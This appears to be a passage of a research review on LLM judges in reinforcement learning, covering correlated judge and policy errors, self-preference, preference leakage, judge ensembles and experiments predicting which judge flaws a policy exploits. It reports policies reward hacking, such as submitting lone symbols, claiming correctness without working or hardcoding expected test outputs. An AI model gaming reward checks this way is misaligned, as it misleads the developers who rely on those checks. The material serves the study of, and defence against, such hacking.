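The 90% judge makes half as many errors as the others, but the policy also makes four fifths of those errors. The 90% judge therefore accepts twice as many wrong answers as the weaker judge whose errors are independent of the policy's, although it rejects far fewer right ones.

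When questions have more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If they choose the same wrong option on only 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge in the second row misses 36% of the policy's errors instead of 60%. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to the probabilities it gives to the options.

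The assumption that a judge accepts any answer it would have given itself is somewhat pessimistic. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the share of steps they classified correctly was usually larger than the share they had written correctly. This result is only suggestive, because a model that rejected nearly every step would also score well if most of the steps were wrong.

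### Whether more capable models err more alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance.

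Random choice is a weak baseline, because a question often has one especially tempting wrong option. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. The table gives regression estimates from the HuggingFace data for the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. A standard deviation is the typical spread among the models.

| Difference between pairs of models | Change in agreement when both are wrong |
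|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points |
| One model more accurate by a standard deviation, the other average | About +1.4 points |
| Both models more accurate by a standard deviation | +5.0 points |
| Sizes further apart by a standard deviation | About −2 points |

More accurate models make more similar mistakes, but mainly when both models are accurate. Improving only the judge, while the policy stays average, should have little effect on how similar their errors are, and a growing difference in size would make the errors slightly less similar. Choosing a judge from the same company and with the same architecture as the policy has a much larger effect, increasing the similarity by about 14 points. Canceling that increase would take a size difference of more than six standard deviations.

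On Helm, which has more of the leading commercial models, accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement between two models rose by 5.5 points when one was a standard deviation more accurate and by 13.6 points when both were. It rose by only 2.2 points when both models came from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two collections of difficult questions, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the increase, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Because the models in each group were about equally capable, the result applies more directly to a frontier policy graded by an equally capable model than to a small policy graded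 by a large one.

*Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, cites both studies to support its assumption that as models become more capable, they lose the errors unique to each model faster than the errors they share. If that is right, a larger judge makes fewer errors, but another model is less likely to notice those that remain.

### Whether larger judges catch more

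To test how a judge's similarity to the model it grades affects its grading, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. They measured similarity and true accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

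All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families. Some of this was justified, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good too. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell but remained positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. In two of the three families with more than one size of judge, the larger judge had the lower correlation. Qwen2.5 72B had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for the 7B judge, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.45, compared with 0.65 for the 8B judge. The two Gemma judges had the same correlation. So a larger judge may be less biased towards similar models, even if large models make more similar mistakes.

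Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how often judges accept wrong answers. They had 21 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine tests and check their own and one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more accurate judges overall. However, compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

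Part of the increase probably comes from difficulty, since a strong model's wrong answers are mostly on hard problems. But difficulty can't easily explain why larger DeepSeek judges tended to accept more of the wrong answers from other DeepSeek models.

Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the policy's answers that are right. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is 9 points. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was largest when a model judged other families and close to zero when it judged itself. These models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check may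 find few remaining errors. Qwen3 checked its work in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for older families.

The judge's errors can matter more than its size when the policy is the stronger model. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had already learned the task. The larger models gained an average of 7.4 points and became more accurate than the smaller ones. They gained more on tasks where the two models' initial errors were less alike, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. This was supervised training on fixed labels, so the larger models could not search for a judge's weaknesses.

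### Favouring its own text

A judge may overlook a policy's mistakes because it favours text like its own, because the policy learned from the judge's outputs, or because both learned from the same data. Replacing the judge with another company's model should solve the first problem, may solve the second and often won't solve the third.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles without being told who wrote them. For each pair of models, the two models' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Real differences in quality can't explain this, because two sets of summaries can't each be better than the other. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

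To test whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognize them. When the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries in one of the two datasets, the GPT models preferred whichever summary carried their own name. These results make a causal link plausible, but the researchers caution that the correlation doesn't prove one.

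On questions with known answers, much of a strong model's preference for its own answers is justified because those answers are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. More accurate models generally gave fewer wrong answers, but when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely to choose it. Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict made this error less common.

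For a model that grades itself during training, the 86% is more relevant than the 97%, because training reinforces the wrong answers that the judge accepts. But the figure may not measure favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong often lacks the ability to solve it, and might accept another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Only the difference counts as self-preference. This affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the author's style won't help a judge that can't solve the problem.

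*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes a related correction by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank a medical answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places, however good the answer is.

Adjusting for quality can entirely remove a judge's apparent preference for its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges at first seemed to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent preference, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. No self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Evidence that judges favour models from their own family may be more robust. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found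 this bias, including one on grading with rubrics.

Self-preference does less damage in some training methods than these comparisons suggest. Under GRPO, a bonus that the judge gives to all of the policy's answers cancels out when the group average is subtracted. The policy is still rewarded for writing the answers that most resemble the judge's own. The full bonus counts when an outside rater compares the policy with another company's model.

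### Favouring a model that learned from it

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. If they then use the larger model as the judge, it grades a policy that was trained on its own answers. NVIDIA's first Nemotron 3 judge was in effect doing this. A large judge from the policy's own family is especially likely to have supplied the training answers.

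*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge comparisons between the trained copies.

The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a fraction of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and its score is 10/50, or 20%. The final score is the average of the two students' scores. The table shows how the final score for students built from Mistral 7B changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

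| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate student model. A developer might therefore unknowingly use a judge whose outputs had indirectly shaped the policy.

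These scores are for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. Because the score can't detect a preference that both judges share, this could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both preferred the same style and favoured each other's students as much as their own.

Judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, so their bias toward those answers doesn't seem to depend on recognition. A small classifier could tell the students apart with 82% accuracy, which suggests that the students had picked up distinctive habits from their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The smallest students had the highest bias scores, perhaps because they learned more of the teacher's surface habits than of its substance. That is a drawback for developers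 who pair a small policy with a large judge.

The training method also affects the score. The 23.6% score came from training the student on the teacher's answers, while training it with DPO on the teacher's preferences gave 5.2%. Li and colleagues did not test long reinforcement learning runs, where a policy would have far more opportunity to learn what the judge tends to reward.

### Common training data

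Models can also share errors when neither has learned directly from the other. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. *Three Ceilings* cites a 2026 audit by Kuai and colleagues that attributes such similarities to shared training text, imitation of other models and similar fine-tuning methods. Kuai and colleagues also found that judges approved too many answers from models whose behaviour was more closely linked to their own.

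Models' errors also overlap outside exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though these figures come from earlier research on other questions.

Lu and colleagues found that, even among judges from other families, those whose own solutions more closely resembled the policy's accepted more of its wrong answers. Whether a judge comes from a different company is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will notice the policy's errors. A developer would do better to compare the two models' mistakes on questions with known answers.

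### Several judges instead of one

One remedy is to use several judges, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Early experiments combined reward models that differed only in the randomness of their training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that these ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the members disagreed, worked better than a plain average. If three judges score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63 but the lowest score is 0.2, so the policy gains little from fooling two of them. With PPO, the ensembles still needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely.

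That experiment used a learned gold standard, so it could not reveal errors that the ensemble shared with the gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models takes a great deal of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used less compute by attaching three scoring layers to one shared model, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. This may mean that the separate models hadn't differed much.

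A short formula shows why adding judges stops helping. If each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. With $\rho$ at 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges would leave 40% of the variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best by the members' average judgment, including any bias they share.

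Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a mixed panel really has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

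$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, a panel of any size could be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably disagree with the majority of people, but the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges even on items where most people agreed.

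The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On three other tests, including one of which answers people prefer, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Earlier work had reported that panels of small models beat a single large judge, but Kohli points out that this work compared panels with the average judge, not the best. A developer needs some answers with known labels to find out which judge is best.

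Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different companies (about 0.39 on average) than between judges from the same company (about 0.44). The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. This seems to conflict with the evidence that judges from other families catch more errors, but Kohli had only two same-company pairs, and all nine judges were fairly capable. Among Kim and colleagues' leading models, too, accuracy mattered more than company. A judge from another family is probably still a good choice for a small or mid-sized policy, but it may offer much less protection for a frontier policy.

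Asking the judges to reason first also failed to make the panel more independent. It raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers. Working through a mathematics problem can expose a mistake, but reasoning about an ambiguous sentence may lead several models to the same interpretation.

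Shared errors also weaken panels used to detect reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, for example, misses any mistake that even one of the three panel models shared with the training judge.

*JuryProbe* (2026) tests a panel's agreement before relying on it by measuring how often the judges jointly accept claims that the researchers have deliberately made false. Where the risk is high, it also checks the claims the panel accepts against evidence. Li and colleagues used a separate set of human labels to correct GPT-4's scores for its student models, which cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Instructing the judge to be impartial didn't help.

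## Experiments on which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

Comparing the mistakes of finished models shows which errors a policy could exploit, but training can only reward answers that the policy writes. If a judge always accepts some kind of nonsense that the policy never produces, the error does no harm. Several experiments from 2026 plant or measure specific judge errors to find out which ones a policy learns to exploit.

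### Exposure

Errors that follow no pattern do fairly little damage. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, and nothing else about an answer affects its errors. Gupta and Joshi explain that these errors then multiply GRPO's learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A judge that randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones leaves 70% of the reward signal, so the policy still learns in the right direction. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact checker scored every answer alongside the flawed judge. Random noise only weakened the reward signal, and flaws that preserved the ranking of answers did no harm. The policy did learn to exploit judges that were too lenient. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites similar experiments, in which random errors in up to 15% of rewards did little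 damage, but systematic false positives could make training collapse.

An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce that feature, but only if it already does so now and then. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F.$$

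Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ (the propensity) is the share of the policy's answers of a given kind, and $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that kind.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. One kind of wrong answer appears once in 1,000 tries and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, while another appears once in 50 tries and is accepted 30% of the time. On average, the rare kind earns 0.23 undeserved rewards per step and the common kind earns 1.5. The policy will probably learn the common kind sooner, although the rare kind would look worse in a test of the judge alone.

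### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. They used 14 families of wrong answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. Answers in every family avoid the problem, for example by containing only symbols or by claiming to be correct without showing any working. A program assigned an answer to a family only if that family's pattern dominated it, so answers with real mathematical work never counted. The judges had the right answer and only needed to compare it with the policy's.

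To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers gave each judge a typical answer from each family on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The untouched policy had written answers from these families only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for a short run. For each family, the researchers therefore replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the policy's fine-tuning examples with answers from that family. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that a family common in one was rare in another while the judge's flaws stayed the same.

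The experiments used 33 seeded runs of 300 steps each against seven judges, giving 462 combinations of run and family. A family counted as exploited once its accepted wrong answers, as a share of evaluation answers, were at least five percentage points above their starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited at least one family in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first family it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That family had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in two. The policy exploited no family with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step in these runs.

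The researchers also calculated the chance that an exploited family had a higher exposure than an unexploited one. In the 24 runs with their four main judges, it was 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. The false-positive rate does nearly as well because it rules out the many families that a judge rarely accepts, but it is much less useful for choosing among the rest. The judges' accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers scored 0.379, worse than guessing, because the policy exploited some of the more accurate judges.

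Seeding all 14 families replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two families, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In four of them, the winning family had 3.6 to 5.6 times the propensity of the other family, although the judge accepted the other family more often.

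These results help explain why, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a policy exploited a fine-tuned checker but not the ordinary model it was trained from, although empty symbols fooled both at similar rates. Those rates were averages over several symbols. On one symbol that the policy had learned to write, Lyu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 63% for the fine-tuned checker and 13% for the ordinary one. When they trained identical policies against both on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs, but the ordinary one only in the single run where the highest exposure passed 1.92. Huang and colleagues' policy may therefore have been able to exploit the ordinary checker but rarely been rewarded for trying.

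Exposure also predicted the timing. In the researchers' fit, exploitation begins at step $t$ for an exposure of $x$, where

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x.$$

An exposure of 2 corresponds to exploitation at about step 138, and doubling the exposure moves it to about step 67. Blocking a single flaw delayed exploitation only slightly. When the researchers added a rule that rejected the family of exploits the policy had learned in an earlier run, the policy exploited another family only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

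Exposure predicts later exploits less well than it predicts the first. Once one pattern fills most of the answers to a problem, another can earn above-average credit only if the judge accepts it even more often. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later one had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. The judge's worst flaws may therefore matter more in long runs than in short ones, as long as the policy keeps producing answers that trigger them.

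### Why hard problems invite exploitation

All the exploits in the main runs occurred on hard problems, of which the untrained policy solved about 17%. None occurred on easy ones, of which it solved 76%. GRPO's arithmetic offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer earns a credit of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Each accepted answer earns 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight, but only 0.72 if it accepts five. On an easy problem, an exploit competes with right answers that earn the same reward.

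A more capable policy can solve more of the same problems easily, so it gains less from an exploit. This effect opposes the one in the gap account, in which a more capable policy exploits a given judge sooner. A more capable policy might also find subtler exploits, but these runs could not test that because they used only one size of policy and a fixed list of patterns.

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on writing tasks with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The word spread to half of the answers by step 38 with a nearly impossible visible task, by step 47 with a trivially easy one, and by step 77 with a moderately difficult one. The result for the easy task differs from the mathematics experiments, probably because Prime Intellect added the bonus on top of the reward for a good answer.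 In the mathematics experiments, a right answer already earned the full reward, so an exploit could add nothing.

### Judges of different sizes

The table shows how often six judges accepted two of the 14 kinds of non-answer.

| Judge | Parameters | Accepts a lone symbol | Accepts an opening phrase with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5B | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 13% | 37% |
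| Fine-tuned version of the same model | 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 35B (3B active) | 85% | 3% |

A judge's size predicted these flaws poorly. The smallest judge, trained to give verdicts without reasoning, was almost impossible to fool. The largest accepted a single symbol as an answer on most problems. The policy learned to exploit that judge after a high dose of seeding, but not after the lowest dose, as Lyu and colleagues had predicted. They didn't train a policy against the 27-billion-parameter judge, because its highest possible exposure was below 0.17.

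The comparison is weaker evidence about judges of essays or other open-ended work. These flaws are crude, and the 35-billion-parameter judge had its reasoning turned off. But auditing one pattern took only 471 short verdicts, so a developer can easily check for such flaws before paying for a larger judge.

### Rare errors are slow to spread

The fine-tuned checker was badly flawed, but an unseeded policy trained against it for 300 steps wrote only five of these non-answers in 76,800 attempts and exploited none of them. The researchers also built a judge that accepted any answer not placed in the required box. A policy trained against that judge began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 undeserved rewards, presumably because leaving out the box is a common mistake.

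Rarity may only delay exploitation. The untouched policy's exposure was below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every non-answer, and extending the timing formula that far suggests a wait of more than 10,000 steps. That is well outside the range of the data, but Prime Intellect did see rare behaviour spread in its runs. For stories about an ancient forest, it planted bonuses for words of differing rarity:

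| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | Over 100 (48% had it at step 100) |

The research group EleutherAI suggests that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the starting hack rate multiplied by the total number of answers in the run is many orders of magnitude below one. It adds that such low rates are hard to estimate because so many different texts can count as a hack. With 4,000 samples, the mathematics study could easily have missed hacks rarer than about one in 1,300 answers, and a long run may involve millions.

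The starting rate can also mislead when the training conditions change. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Policies that hacked more before training did not always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. Writing more answers per problem or starting with the easy problems could speed this up. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. This doesn't contradict the results on exposure, which compare flaws within one run, under the same conditions.

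Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. It predicted the median onset of hacking for a 4-billion-parameter policy with an error of about 11%. They used it to choose problem orders that roughly doubled the time before hacking took over.

### A planted bias in a judge of fixed size

When researchers compare judges of different sizes, the judges' flaws differ as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with an environment called CHERRL, which uses the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in two roles. In one role it grades the answer against a rubric, giving a clean score. In the other it looks for a planted feature, and the policy's reward is

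$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + \alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. Any difference in how soon the policy exploits the bonus must come from the feature, the task or chance, since the judge's capacity never changes.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and on medical questions. In each subject they planted one preference per run, for certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed signals both passed set thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the preferred feature. To make the date less arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

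| Task | Planted preference | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | – | – |
| Medicine | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
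| Medicine | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Format | None | – | – |

The researchers attribute the two failures to the policy seldom using a tone of blessing when following instructions or a rigid format when answering medical questions, which gave it few chances to receive the bonus. They didn't train it for longer to check.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. In both subjects, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. If a feature tends to accompany good answers, ordinary learning makes it more common even before the bonus has much effect. A policy's propensity can therefore rise for legitimate reasons during a run, which a measurement at the start would miss. With only six runs,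 though, chance could account for some of the pattern.

Raising the size of the judge's error, $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation begin earlier, but by less than one might expect. The onset moved from step 133 to step 70 for words in medicine, and only from step 316 to step 262 for format in instruction following.

The policy's skill affected how quickly exploitation grew. When asked directly, the policy could produce the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and exploitation of the format bonus grew much more slowly than exploitation of the other features. A more capable policy might well have exploited the format bonus faster, as the gap account predicts, but the study had only one policy.

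Hacking also damaged performance on the task. On the instruction-following benchmark, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias, while all three hacked versions ended below the starting score. On the medical benchmark, the scores were 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and only the self-praising policy fell below the starting score. A general test graded by another language model could make hacking look beneficial. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias.

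A preference for certain words has also caused problems in production. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, and the pattern spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but only after it had begun training GPT-5.5.

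### Mistakes the policy already makes

A policy does not need to be seeded with errors that it shares with its judge, because it already makes them. In Zhou's self-play experiments, about half of the policy's answers before training were wrong answers that it accepted when acting as its own judge. By comparison, the lowest exposure that led to an exploit in the mathematics runs was 1.92 in 256 answers, or 0.75%.

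Even with high exposure, an answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the alternatives. Zhou's judge at first accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so the average mistake was at a disadvantage. Only the most convincing mistakes are likely to spread, especially on problems where the policy has no right answer to compete with them. This fits Zhou's finding that acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat. When the same training method rewarded right answers instead, acceptance did not rise in this way.

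Training also created new shared errors. After self-play, 255 newly accepted wrong answers fooled judges from all three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). For 117 of these, none of the three judges had accepted the policy's answer before training. Studies of error correlation compare two models' mistakes before one has trained against the other, so they can underestimate how many mistakes the models will share afterwards.

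Using all three judges as the reward made the problem worse. Zhou rewarded an answer only if every judge accepted it, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. To earn the reward with a wrong answer, the policy had to make mistakes that all three judges missed, and the Qwen judge often missed them too.

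How far this can go depends on how often the policy fails. If $a$ is its accuracy, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a \le 1 - a,$$

because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The outcome also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, hacking appeared in three of five runs.

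Shared mistakes may spread less easily from one problem to another than tricks do. In one of Deng and colleagues' programming environments, ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests were fairly common. Programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but they took over. A faulty method for one problem may be useless on the next, but a policy can write expected outputs into almost any program.

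Even so, a policy starts earning rewards for shared mistakes as soon as training begins. In Wang's arithmetic experiments, the best judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training, or about seven undeserved rewards in every step of 64 answers. A larger judge would help only if it rejected more of these mistakes, and developers can't check this with a test made of symbols and empty claims. They can check it by having each candidate judge grade the policy's wrong answers to problems with known solutions, and should repeat the test during training as the mistakes change.
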